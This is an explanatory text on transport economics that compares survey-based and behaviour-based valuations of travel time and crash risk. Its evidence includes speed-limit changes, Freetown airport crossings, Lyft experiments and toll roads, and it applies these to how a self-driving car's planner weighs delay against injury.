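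Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the risk reductions in many surveys are too small to mean anything to respondents, which may partly explain the unstable answers. People can respond to the size of a reduction when the danger is familiar. Bhattacharya, Alberini and Cropper (2007), in *The value of mortality risk reductions in Delhi, India*, found that commuters offered more for larger reductions in road risk, and more if they had long commutes or rode motorcycles.

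A designer can easily test any of these aids by offering half the respondents a risk reduction three times as large as the other half's and calculating the exchange rate separately for each group. If the group offered the larger reduction gives 1,000 hours per minor injury and the other gives 3,000, the designer should test the planner across that whole range, even if the margin of error around the combined average is only a few per cent.

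## What real travel choices reveal about risk and time

Survey answers change with the wording of the question, so economists also study the choices people make when the delay, fare and danger are real. Like a designer's choice of speed, a driver's choice between a faster road and a safer one gives only an upper or lower bound on the exchange rate between time and risk, but many different choices can narrow the range. If most drivers accept a road that saves 150,000 hours per extra expected death and refuse one that saves 50,000, the typical exchange rate is between those two figures.

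This reasoning works only if the drivers know the risk, bear it themselves and have a real alternative. If the danger falls on pedestrians, the drivers' choice doesn't show what the pedestrians would accept. And if a flood has closed the slower road, there is no choice to interpret.

### A speed limit that states could raise

In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates. Forty states did so within about a year, seven kept the old limit, and three had no rural interstates. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) treats the states' decision as a choice between saving travel time and preventing deaths.

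Comparing speeds with deaths would have misled the two economists, because drivers slow down where a road is dangerous. In the raw data, speed and deaths were almost unrelated. They therefore used the change in the law, which altered speeds for a reason unconnected with weather or road conditions. They compared rural interstates in 21 states that adopted the higher limit with those in the seven states that kept 55 mph. They also compared them with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the new law did not allow a higher limit.

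The higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third of that amount.

A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), shows where such a figure comes from. Between 1982 and 1986, rural interstates in the adopting states had 6.122 billion hours of travel and 5,187 deaths, or about 1.18 million hours per death. The statistical model found that a 10% rise in deaths went with a fall of 1% to 1.1% in travel time. The hours gained per additional death were therefore about a tenth of 1.18 million:

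| Comparison | Fall in travel time for a 1% rise in deaths | Hours saved per death | Value at $12.33 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural interstates only | 0.113% | 133,000 | $1.64 million |
| With other road types | 0.099% | 117,000 | $1.44 million |

The 125,000 hours are an upper bound on what adopting states would demand for each death. A state that demanded at least 200,000 hours would not have adopted the limit, but a state that demanded 20,000 would have adopted it, as would one that demanded 120,000. Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate what states demanded by modelling which ones adopted the limit. In the 2002 version of their study, most of these estimates were below $1.54 million, but they were very imprecise.

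At 125,000 hours per statistical life, a planner would delay a trip by up to 7.5 minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, a fifth of the delay at official US values. If a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, avoiding one is worth at most 375 hours. That is below the break-even point of 1,667 hours in the two-route example, so the car would take the faster route.

Counting hours per person instead of per vehicle raises the ceiling. The companion paper calculates vehicle-hours from miles driven and average speed, but it counts the deaths of individual people. At an average of 1.52 people per car, the figure used in the federal level-crossing example, 125,000 vehicle-hours become 190,000 person-hours. A minor injury is then equivalent to at most 570 hours, and the car still takes the faster route.

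### Whose choice the speed limit was

State legislators made the decision, and most of the people who saved time or bore the risk could influence it only by voting. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that lawmakers understood the trade-off and acted for a driver whose views were near the middle of the range. They cite a widely distributed 1984 National Research Council report on the effects of higher speeds. They also note that no adopting state reversed its decision, as some might have done if voters had objected.

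Autor (2004), in his lecture notes *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life*, adds that it was critical that some states declined to raise their speed limits. If every state had raised its limit, it would be hard to argue that each had weighed the hours saved against the deaths. The seven refusals are consistent with such weighing, though a legislature can refuse for many reasons.

The assumption about knowledge is the weaker one. A legislator could have read the 1984 report and still not have expected deaths to rise by 35%. If lawmakers expected a 15% rise and the same gain in speed, they thought they were getting about 290,000 hours per death. That number, more than twice the published figure, would then be the ceiling on what they demanded, because their choice reflects the outcomes they expected.

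Some states may also have valued benefits other than saved time. Congress changed the law partly because of dissatisfaction with a limit that the federal government imposed and enforced. A state that also valued setting its own rules or sparing its drivers fines might have demanded more than 125,000 hours per death if time had been the only benefit. But the saved hours also had to make up for additional injuries, so a state might have accepted fewer hours per death if there had been no such injuries.

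An estimate from a single state establishes little. The value of the time saved per death ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could explain the whole spread. Only three of the 21 estimates were statistically significant. The weighted average of all 21 was $1.14 million, but the average of those three was $2.31 million. If a different researcher had studied each state and journals had published only the significant results, the published average would have been about twice as high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that the same bias affects other research on the price of safety. This is a reason for caution about the official US value of a statistical life, which averages published studies of wages.

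### Four ways to reach an airport

In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) studied how passengers chose to cross the wide estuary between Sierra Leone's international airport and the capital, Freetown. The road around the estuary takes more than six hours.

| Transport | Fare | Time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 |
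| Hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 |
| Ferry and bus | $2, or $5 in the VIP section | 100 minutes | 4.43 |
| Helicopter | highest of the four | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

Interviewers approached every fourth passenger at the landings in August and September 2012, and nobody refused. They recorded how each person was crossing and asked about up to four earlier trips, which gave 1,793 trips by 561 people. The helicopter had stopped flying by then and the hovercraft had run only intermittently, so many people had chosen from different sets of options at different times. This helped the researchers see what people used when their first choice was unavailable.

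The water taxi cost $38 more than the cheapest ferry ticket, saved 55 minutes, and lowered the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. León and Miguel value each person's time at their hourly wage. The African travellers earned an average of $29.90 an hour, adjusted for local prices, so 55 minutes were worth $27.41 at that wage. Subtracting this from the $38 leaves $10.59 as the price of the lower risk. Dividing that by the reduction in risk gives a break-even value of about $563,000 per statistical life. A traveller who earns the average wage and considers only cost, time and risk would choose the water taxi over the ferry if they valued a statistical life at more than that.

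| Value of an hour | Net cost of the water taxi | Break-even value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| $13 | $26.08 | $1.39 million |
| $29.90 | $10.59 | $563,000 |
| $47.60 | −$5.63 | below zero |

The last row uses the average wage of travellers from outside Africa. At that wage, a traveller should prefer the water taxi even with no interest in safety, so choosing it over the ferry reveals nothing about the value of a life. Evidence about these travellers has to come from their other choices and from people on lower wages.

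The full analysis used mixed logit, which lets preferences vary from person to person, and accounted for travellers' ratings of each kind of transport's seats, noise, crowding, landing places and "quality of the clientele". The average value of a statistical life was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for non-African travellers. Without the ratings, the figures were $295,000 and $1.01 million. Including them almost doubled the African estimate, so it could change again if the ratings missed something that mattered to passengers.

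Dividing each value by the group's average hourly wage gives about 19,300 hours per statistical life for Africans and 19,400 for the others, so the two values are nearly equal in hours despite the gap in dollars. Both groups would accept a delay of up to about 70 seconds to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. But this conversion assumes that people value their time at their full wage. If the average African traveller valued an hour at half the wage, the break-even value in the ferry comparison would rise from $563,000 to $1.29 million.

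The estimates are also a poor guide to how values change with income. In an earlier version of the study, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2013) reported the same two averages and concluded that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 1.77%. In the 2016 version, the effect is less than 1%. Income and fatalistic attitudes together account for only about a third of the gap between the groups.

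### What the passengers believed

The airport meets two of the conditions well, because passengers bore the risk themselves and had real alternatives. It is much less clear whether they knew the risk. Accidents were big news in Freetown, and 63% of travellers correctly ranked the helicopter as the most dangerous option. But 60% thought the ferry was the safest, although it had the second-worst record. Only 7% named the water taxi as the safest, which had the best record.

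This mistake can make a choice for safety look like a choice to accept danger. Most ferry passengers (84%) gave safety as a reason for taking the ferry. The model counts them as accepting extra danger to save money, but many believed the ferry was safer as well as cheaper. Their choices lower the estimated value of a life even if they care a great deal about safety.

León and Miguel checked whether better-informed people behaved differently. Sierra Leoneans, who had heard more about the accidents, gave similar results to other Africans, and leaving out trips by first-time visitors barely changed the results. These checks are only partly reassuring, since local people and regular travellers could share the same false belief about the ferry.

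The passengers may not have been so wrong, because the calculated risks come from a handful of accidents. An analyst working from so few events can misjudge risk as badly as a passenger can. The water taxi had one recorded accident between December 2008 and the survey, and a second with as many deaths would have doubled its calculated risk to 5.1 per 100,000, higher than the ferry's.

### Paying to wait less

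Both studies convert time into money at the full wage, but a company can measure the value of time directly by changing prices and delays at random. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports two such experiments with the ride-hailing company Lyft. The app showed people a price and a waiting time before they decided whether to order a car. Lyft randomly varied the prices and added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to some people's waits. The data covered 3.7 million customers in 13 US cities, who opened the app 14.8 million times.

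A 1% higher price reduced orders by 0.59%, while a 1% longer wait reduced them by 0.043%. According to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*, the average price was $13.83 and the average wait was 3.08 minutes. The value of time follows from these four numbers:

(0.043 ÷ 0.59) × ($13.83 ÷ 3.08 minutes) × 60 = about $19.60 an hour

The published estimate, from the full data, is $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars. That is about 75% of the average after-tax wage and roughly 35% higher than $14.20, which the researchers give as the highest value the US government would use.

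This difference is enough to change a car's route. In 2015 dollars, the official value of a minor injury was $28,800, which is worth about 2,030 hours at the government's $14.20 an hour but about 1,490 at Lyft's $19.38. The break-even point in the two-route example lies between these two numbers of hours, so the car takes the slower route with the government's value of time and the faster one with Lyft's.

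But the experiments measured time spent waiting for a car, and most of the delays a planner causes happen during the ride. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that people value the two equally, and say that no experiment has tested this. They think their figure may be too low for time stuck in traffic, because people waiting at home can do something else. Federal guidance implies that the figure is too high, since it values waiting at twice the rate for time in a vehicle. If that is right, an hour in the car is worth only $9.69, and a minor injury is equivalent to almost 3,000 hours in the car.

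People also valued time 50% more during commuting peaks than at other times, 20% more in city centres than in suburbs, and 10% more on weekdays than at weekends. Each extra minute mattered more to them when the wait was already long, whereas a simple planner gives every minute the same weight. An engineer could adjust for these differences, but putting a higher weight on delay at rush hour would expose cyclists to more risk, just as counting passengers does.

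Goldszmidt and colleagues mention two studies from the same period, in Houston and Prague, that used ordinary variation in fares and waits instead of an experiment. None of this work gives an exchange rate between risk and time by itself, because the customers weren't choosing between levels of danger. A company could hardly vary customers' chance of injury at random, as it can with four extra minutes of waiting.

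### Minutes that drivers think they save

Drivers trade time against risk whenever they choose a speed, so their speeds look like ideal evidence of how they value the two. The NSW Government (2022) states in a road-safety factsheet that driving 5 km/h over the limit in a 60 km/h zone saves 75 seconds on an average commute and doubles the risk of a crash. Suppose the chance of an injury crash at the limit is 1 in 100,000 per commute, a figure invented for this example. A driver who speeds accepts an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury crash to save 75 seconds, and so seems to value avoiding such a crash at less than 7.5 million seconds, or about 2,080 hours.

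That conclusion holds only if the driver knows both numbers. A driver who thinks speeding raises the risk by 10% believes the added chance of an injury crash is one in a million, and could drive the same way while valuing avoiding such a crash at up to 20,800 hours.

Drivers are not much better informed about time. *Speeding in urban environments* tracked 106 drivers for five weeks and found that speeding saved the average driver 26 seconds a day, or two minutes a week. This is far less than the factsheet's 75 seconds per commute, a saving that would require about 16 km of uninterrupted driving at the higher speed.

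People make a predictable mistake when they estimate such savings. The psychologist Ola Svenson named it the time-saving bias: people overestimate the time they save by speeding up when they are already going fast, and underestimate it when they are going slowly. The correct formula is:

time saved = distance ÷ old speed − distance ÷ new speed

*Exploring the time-saving bias* (Peer, 2010) gives a formula from Svenson that describes people's typical estimates of the time saved by going faster. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by the increase in speed, then divides by the new speed to give the judged saving in minutes. The table shows the results of both formulas for a ten-mile trip.

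| Change in speed | Actual minutes saved | Minutes people would typically estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 mph | 20 − 15 = 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 to 70 mph | 12 − 8.6 = 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 70 to 80 mph | 8.6 − 7.5 = 1.1 | 2.0 |

Going from 30 to 40 mph saves nearly five times as much time as going from 70 to 80 over the same distance, but the second formula predicts that people will think it saves only twice as much. Someone who drives at 80 instead of 70 accepts extra danger to save what feels like two minutes. An analyst who assumes the driver accepted that danger to save the actual 1.1 minutes will conclude that the driver values safety about half as much as they really do.

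The bias affects the speeds people choose as well as their arithmetic. When Peer asked drivers how fast they would have to go to finish a trip sooner, they named speeds 9% to 12% too high. Experience helps somewhat. *The time-saving bias*, a paper on driving-simulator research, cites a field study in which taxi drivers on real journeys overestimated their savings by less than other drivers did. Teaching seems to help less. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, found that after instruction drivers estimated smaller time savings and preferred lower speeds, but their estimates were no more accurate.

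### Dangers that drivers underestimate

Mistakes about risk are larger. *Different heuristics and same bias* (Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson, 2018) asked 123 Americans to imagine a road with 100 deaths a year at an average speed of 50 mph, and to estimate the deaths at 70 mph. Their average answer was 150. The correct answer is about 384, because fatal crashes rise roughly with the fourth power of speed and 1.4⁴ is 3.84.

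A driver who underestimates the added risk by the same proportion, and overestimates the time saved by as much as the formula predicts, will seem nearly eight times less concerned about safety than they are. A planner that learned its weights from recorded driving could therefore give safety too little weight. The evidence comes from an online questionnaire, so drivers may make smaller errors on the road, but nothing suggests that they make none.

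Drivers also think the danger applies mainly to other people. Participants in the same study rated themselves above the average American driver on skill, smoothness and anticipation, and most of all on safety. A driver who believes their own risk is half the average will accept twice as much measured risk for each minute saved, even if they value safety just as much.

Enforcement distorts the evidence in the opposite direction. The drivers in NZTA's study said that both penalties and the safety risk kept them from speeding. Suppose speeding on a trip carries a 1 in 200 chance of a $200 fine. The expected fine is $1, which is worth three minutes at $20 an hour. A driver who gives up two minutes to stay within the limit might be doing so only to avoid the fine, and an analyst who ignores the fine would mistake this for concern about injuries.

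Svenson and colleagues described a car that brakes from 15 mph and stops just short of a child. They asked people how fast the car would hit the child if it had started at 25 mph. The average answer was 14 mph. In fact, the car would still be going 25 mph, because it would reach the child before the driver had time to brake.

The driver in that question saves time while the child bears most of the danger. If half the added harm from a higher speed falls on people outside the car and the driver ignores it, an analyst who counts all the harm will infer an exchange rate half as high as the one the driver applies to their own safety. Correcting for this would recover the driver's rate, but the child never chose the speed, and the analyst cannot learn from the driver's choices how much delay people on the street would want a car to accept for their sake.

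## Why stated and revealed valuations differ, and which to use

Researchers can survey people on the street about how they would trade delay against danger, but the answers are useful only if people choose between imaginary trips much as they do when the delay and danger are real. The table compares evidence from imaginary and real choices in hours per statistical life.

| Evidence | Hours per statistical life | Delay for a one-in-a-million chance of death | Hours per minor injury |
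|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to Sierra Leone's airport | 19,300 | 1.2 minutes | 58 |
| US speed limits | at most 125,000 | 7.5 minutes | 375 |
| European route-choice survey | 384,000 | 23 minutes | 1,150 |
| US official values | 628,000 | 38 minutes | 1,885 |

The last column counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death. The break-even point in the two-route example is 1,667 hours, so the car takes the slower route only under the official values.

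The lowest and highest figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 30, though both come largely from behaviour. The official US value of a life also comes from real choices, since it is based on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are more careful in surveys than in life.

### What else could explain the gap

The European survey gives about three times as many hours per life as the upper bound from US speed limits. Counting hours per person instead of per vehicle raises that bound to 190,000 hours per life and reduces the ratio to two.

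The rest of the gap could come from who decided and what they knew. Motorists in the survey were told the number of deaths on each route, whereas state legislators had to guess how many deaths a higher speed limit would cause. If the legislators expected a 15% rise instead of the 35% that Ashenfelter and Greenstone found, the ceiling on their valuation was about 440,000 person-hours per death, which is above the survey's 384,000. The gap could also be wider than it looks, because the legislators' valuation could be anywhere below the ceiling.

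Country probably matters less, at least among rich countries. The four countries surveyed by Schoeters and colleagues range only from 345,000 to 415,000 hours. Official money values vary far more. *An analysis of official road crash cost estimates in European countries* reports that the values 31 governments place on preventing a death range from €0.7 million to €3.0 million after adjustment for price levels. The method each government used strongly affects its figure, and willingness to pay gives higher values than other methods.

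More than three decades separate the speed limits from the survey, but rising incomes should change the number of hours per statistical life only slowly. If the value of time rises in proportion to income and the value of a life rises by 1.5% for every 1% rise in income, a 50% rise in income would increase the hours per life by only 22%. The choice of a value of time can matter more. Replacing the US government's 2015 value of time with the one from Lyft's customers lowers the official hours per life by about a quarter.

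For minor injuries, the severity fraction is a bigger problem than any of this. The 31 European governments value a slight injury at between 0.03% and 4.2% of a death. At 384,000 hours per life, that is 115 to 16,100 hours per injury.

### The same choice in a survey and on the road

A fair test would give the same people the same choice and change only whether it is real. Studies of two toll roads in southern California come close to this. On State Route 91 in Orange County and Interstate 15 near San Diego, drivers could pay to use express lanes and avoid congestion. Researchers recorded which lanes commuters used and also asked some of them to choose between hypothetical trips. In *Valuing Time and Reliability*, Brownstone and Small (2004) compare the median values of an hour of travel time estimated from the real and hypothetical choices.

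| Road | Real choices | Survey choices |
|---|---|---|
| State Route 91 | $20 | $9 |
| Interstate 15 | $40 | $16 |

On State Route 91, 522 commuters supplied real choices and 81 answered the survey, but only 55 did both, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. On Interstate 15, most people supplied both kinds of answer in one telephone interview, and the gap was at least as wide. (Those drivers already had the device that pays the toll, so they probably valued their time more than most.)

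Drivers also pay for the express lanes because travel times there are more predictable. On State Route 91, reliability accounts for about a third of the express lanes' advantage at peak times, and an analyst who ignored it would attribute the whole toll to time savings. The State Route 91 model estimates reliability separately, so this error can't explain the gap between stated and revealed valuations there.

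Brownstone and Small suggest two explanations. One is that commuters on both roads think the express lanes save them about twice as much time as they really do. Suppose a driver pays $4 to save what feels like 20 minutes but is actually 10. An analyst who uses the actual time saved calculates a value of $24 an hour. When a survey offers the same driver a 20-minute saving, the driver again pays $4, or $12 an hour. The driver's choices are consistent, but the first figure is based on actual minutes and the second on perceived minutes. When a researcher added these misperceptions to a model of real choices on Interstate 15, the estimated value of time didn't change. That is reassuring about the figure from real choices, but it doesn't test whether misperception lowers the figure from surveys.

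The other explanation is poor planning. A commuter may intend to take the free lanes but leave home late and have to pay the toll, whereas surveys describe trips on which the commuter leaves on time.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the valuation people give in a survey and the one they show when the choice is real. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 comparisons between surveys and more realistic choices in several fields. All but two of the 14 transport studies found a significant bias, and surveys usually understated the value of time. For most goods the bias runs the other way, and people say they would pay more than they do. Haghani and colleagues point to the hot-cold empathy gap as an explanation, meaning that calm people underestimate how strongly they will want something when they are upset. Someone filling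 in a questionnaire at home doesn't feel the frustration of a traffic jam, so they may underestimate how much they would pay to avoid one.

One exception is an Australian study, which found that survey values were close to real ones for car travel and significantly higher for public transport. The best evidence also comes from very few places. In *Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences*, Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) count only four transport studies that compare a survey with choices in ordinary traffic, and all four rely on the Californian toll roads.

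### What happens in a simulator

Laboratory experiments can measure stated and revealed valuations under more similar conditions. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, two groups faced identical choices between money and waiting, but only one group knew that its choices could have real consequences. The group making purely hypothetical choices valued time at 70% of the other group's value.

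Fayyaz and colleagues gave 74 people in Sydney the same five route choices in a survey and in a driving simulator. A motorway always took six minutes and cost $1 to $3, while a free city road took between four and twelve minutes. In the simulator, participants had to drive the route they picked, and the researchers took any toll, in one-dollar coins, from a jar that held the participant's reward. Participants chose differently in the simulator than in the survey.

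*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (Sfeir, Hess and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of simulator data from Sydney, gives a clue to the cause. The 83 participants made ten route choices in the simulator and ten in a survey, one to two weeks apart. One route always took five minutes. The other took two minutes with a probability of 60% and seven minutes otherwise, but participants knew only that it could take anywhere from two to seven. Overall, they chose the uncertain route 66.5% of the time in the simulator and 57% in the survey, but the order of the sessions made a large difference.

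| Order | Uncertain route in the survey | Uncertain route in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Survey first | 43% | 66% |
| Simulator first | 70% | 67% |

People who had already driven the routes in the simulator took about the same risks in the survey as they had when driving. So the survey's error may have come more from people's lack of experience than from the lack of real consequences. But the similarity could also be because the drivers wanted to look consistent, or because they had learned in the simulator that the uncertain route was faster on average.

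The averages also combine people whose preferences shifted in opposite directions between the survey and the simulator. The statistical model sorts participants into three groups. About half prefer the uncertain route in both settings, 22% avoid it in the survey but prefer it in the simulator, and 29% tend to do the reverse. Applying one correction factor to every answer would therefore make some answers less accurate. The sample is small, so the exact shares are uncertain, and participants risked only a longer drive, not an injury.

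A change of setting can even reverse a ranking. *Weighting Waiting* reports that a computer survey implied a minute of delay on a motorway entry ramp is 1.6 to 1.7 times as bad as a minute of delay on the motorway, while a driving simulator implied that delay on the motorway is worse. A planner using the survey weights would accept slow motorway traffic to avoid a queue at the ramp, and one using the simulator weights would do the opposite.

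### Whether surveys overstate safety

Researchers can subject participants to real delays but not to real injuries, so the evidence about safety is indirect. The experiments that Haghani and colleagues describe give conflicting results.

In one study of food choices, information about health risks influenced people more, and information about taste less, when the purchase was imaginary than when they had to buy and eat the food. In another, participants who could keep money by giving someone else an electric shock kept more of it when the money and the shocks were real. Both results fit the common suspicion that people present themselves in surveys as more prudent or kinder than they are.

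But people also paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when they would really have to eat it. People want to avoid injury too, so a survey could understate how much they would give up to escape one. For risks to other people, a survey seems more likely to overstate this amount, because the shock experiment is the closest parallel and respondents can give a considerate answer without giving anything up. For people's own risks, it is hard to guess whether a survey would overstate or understate it.

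### Why errors multiply

These biases matter more for an exchange rate than for either value alone, because the rate divides one value by the other. For example, if people's true values are $20,000 for avoiding a minor injury and $20 for an hour, the true exchange rate is 1,000 hours per injury avoided.

| Error in the survey | Injury | Hour | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20 | 1,000 hours |
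| Halves the value of time | $20,000 | $10 | 2,000 hours |
| Halves time and doubles safety | $40,000 | $10 | 4,000 hours |
| Doubles both | $40,000 | $40 | 1,000 hours |

If a survey estimates the value of time at half its true level and the value of safety at twice its true level, the exchange rate between safety and time will be four times too high. In the two-route example, the error in the value of time alone would send the car down the wrong route.

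Errors that change both values by the same proportion cancel out in their ratio. If respondents care little about imaginary money, they will overstate what they would pay for both time and safety, but the ratio may still be right. This is a good reason to take both values from the same people, and ideally from the same question. The official US rate lacks this protection because its value of a life comes from wages and its value of time from household income.

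Haghani and colleagues report that in many studies, people overstated how likely they were to buy a product, or how much they would pay for it in total, but traded its features against each other much as they did in real purchases. The value of time is also a trade-off, but transport surveys often get it wrong. The two transport studies without a significant bias looked at pedestrians choosing evacuation routes, with no money involved. Asking people to trade minutes directly against risk may therefore avoid some of the bias, although two studies of pedestrians are weak evidence for that.

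Hypothetical bias alone could explain the whole difference between the European survey and the speed limits. If the survey's respondents really valued an hour at €32 instead of €16, a correction about as large as the Californian gap, its 384,000 hours per life would fall to 192,000, almost exactly the ceiling from the speed limits in person-hours. If the survey also overstated the value of a life by a factor of two, the figure would be 96,000. Nobody has shown that either correction applies to European motorists.

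### Remedies and their tests

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examine 56 studies of ways to reduce hypothetical bias. The most frequently tested remedy is a script known as cheap talk. Before the questions begin, researchers use it to tell respondents that people often answer differently when a choice is imaginary, suggest why, and ask them to choose as they would in real life. In surveys about food, the script usually lowers the amounts people offer to pay. Results are less consistent when researchers can compare the answers with real purchases. One such study found that the script reduced the bias without eliminating it, and another found that most of the reductions were not statistically significant.

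Cheap talk is usually meant to lower inflated offers, so it suits travel surveys less well. If a survey already understates the value of time, a reminder to be careful with money could make that error worse. The exchange rate between time and safety would stay the same only if offers for safety fell in the same proportion. Still, cheap talk did reduce the bias when researchers compared motorists' survey answers with GPS records of their driving.

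Other remedies have mixed records too:

- **Certainty questions** ask people how sure they are of each choice, so that analysts can adjust for doubtful answers. They also reduced the bias in the GPS study, but researchers disagree about how to make the adjustment, and a bad method can increase the bias.
- **Oaths** to answer honestly made no difference to valuations in three of four studies, including one about travel time, comfort and cost.
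- **Time to think**, such as a night between seeing the options and answering, has lowered offers by up to about 40%. In one study that could check answers against what people later did, those with extra time were further from the truth.
- **Familiar trips** give respondents a journey they have actually made and vary its time or cost. One study of commuters found that this removed the understatement of the value of time. In a laboratory experiment, referring to a real experience lowered the value of time, which would increase the bias.

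Almost half of the tests have no real choices for comparison. Researchers in those studies count a lower offer as an improvement because they assume that the original offer was too high, but for travel time that assumption is often wrong.

A more direct remedy is to give answers real consequences. Researchers can tell respondents that the results will influence policy, but the effects are unpredictable. In a survey about renewable energy, people who believed they would influence policy offered to pay more, while those who believed they would have to pay offered less. It is more convincing if researchers carry out some of the choices. A robotaxi company could let passengers choose between a cheaper, slower ride and a faster one, then give them the ride they chose. This could attach real consequences to choices about time and money, but not to choices about injury.

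### Combining surveys with real choices

Analysts can also estimate one model from both kinds of data. Real choices anchor the results, and the survey supplies combinations of cost, time and risk that the road doesn't offer. Survey answers are often more or less random than real choices, so the model needs a scale parameter, λ, in the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(λV_A) ÷ [exp(λV_A) + exp(λV_B)]

Here V is the part of each option's utility that depends on its attributes. The analyst sets λ to 1 for real choices and estimates it for the survey. A value of 0.5 means that differences between the options have half as much influence on survey answers, because the answers are noisier. The coefficients in this example are invented:

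| Data | Per minute | Per dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | −0.10 | −0.30 | $20 |
| Noisier survey | −0.05 | −0.15 | $20 |
| Biased survey | −0.05 | −0.30 | $10 |

Setting the scale parameter λ to 0.5 reconciles the noisier survey with the real choices. No value of λ reconciles the biased survey, because λ multiplies both coefficients and leaves their ratio unchanged, so it can correct only for noise. Researchers in all these fields broadly agree on few findings, but one is that surveys and real choices differ in scale. Models that combine survey data with data on real choices often predict better than models based on surveys alone.

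*Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability* (Small, Winston and Yan, 2005) applied mixed logit to both survey and real choices on State Route 91. According to Brownstone and Small, an earlier version of the model had separate cost, time and reliability coefficients for the two kinds of choice. Its estimates could therefore show the gap between $9 and $20 instead of averaging the two values.

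Combining data is harder when only the survey includes risk. Suppose real toll choices showed that the European motorists value an hour at €32.20, twice the value implied by their survey answers. An analyst could correct the survey in either of two ways.

| Assumption | Value of a statistical life | Hours per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents gave minutes too little weight | €6.19 million | 192,000 |
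| Respondents gave money too much weight | €12.4 million | 384,000 |

Both corrections match the toll choices perfectly. The first leaves the trade-off between money and risk unchanged, and the second leaves the trade-off between time and risk unchanged. Toll data can't show which is right because drivers weren't choosing between levels of danger. So an engineer who reads that a survey has been "calibrated to real behaviour" should ask which trade-off the analyst left unchanged.

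### Which preference should guide the car

Brownstone and Small lean towards valuations estimated from real choices. They point out that survey values depend heavily on the range of numbers in the questions, and that transport planners need to know how people respond to actual travel times rather than hypothetical ones. An autonomous car's planning software also counts actual minutes, so the same argument applies to its weight on delay.

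The case for using behaviour is much weaker for the weight on injury. Schoeters and colleagues note that researchers can use a survey to explain small risks and check whether people have understood them, while methods based on behaviour assume that people already do. That assumption often fails, as it did for the travellers in Sierra Leone who wrongly thought the ferry was safest. Behaviour also reflects habit and constraint. Someone who takes the cheapest crossing because they can't afford another hasn't shown that they care little about drowning.

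A driver might speed on the way to work but ask, in a survey, for a self-driving car that is as cautious as possible. If speeding saves two minutes and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury crash, the speeding implies that the driver values avoiding such a crash at less than 200,000 minutes (about 3,300 hours) of their time, while the survey answer implies a higher value.

Someone who trusts behaviour will point out that the driver gave up nothing by making the request, has never spent a winter arriving late because the car wouldn't speed, and might switch to a faster setting within a week. But the driving also depends on what the driver believed, as someone who trusts surveys will point out. If the driver thought that speeding saved four minutes and added only a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, speeding is consistent with valuing a crash at up to 66,700 hours. In that case the driving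 and the request don't conflict, and a car that imitated the driving would copy the driver's mistake about the risk.

A designer can find out which account is right. If the driver slows down after learning the true figures, the speeding was an error, and the informed answer is the better guide. If the driver knows the risk, rides in the cautious car for a month and then chooses the faster setting, the original answer was too easy to give. A driver might also speed because an employer docks pay for lateness, which makes minutes worth more on work mornings, even to someone who would rather not speed.

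Real choices are a more reliable guide to how people value time, and informed answers to how they value risk. Commuters experience delays every day and can learn what avoiding them is worth, but hardly anyone learns from experience what a one-in-a-million chance means. The drawback of using a different method for each value is that errors a single method would introduce into both no longer cancel.

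An experiment like the one in Sydney could avoid this by replacing the toll with a carefully explained crash risk. Participants would choose between a slower route and a more dangerous one, then sit through any delay they had chosen. The injuries would still be hypothetical while the delay was real, so the experiment would probably give safety too little weight, whereas an ordinary survey tends to give time too little weight. A designer who ran both could test the planner across the range between the two resulting exchange rates between time and risk.

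## How valuations change when a machine drives and others share the risk

Most of the valuations so far come from people who were driving, or imagined that they were. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot brake or steer, and may want more safety to make up for that. The passenger can also read, work or sleep, and so may mind a delay less. Both changes would raise the exchange rate.

The European route-choice survey implies that human drivers value avoiding a minor injury at about 1,150 hours, if a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death. The adjustments in this table are invented, but some studies have found changes of about this size.

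| Change when a machine drives | Hours per minor injury | Choice in the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,150 | faster |
| An hour costs the passenger a quarter less | 1,530 | faster |
| An injury counts 1.5 times as much | 1,725 | slower |
| Both | 2,300 | slower |

### How much safer people want a machine to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), an early survey of 499 people, found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth that of current traffic.

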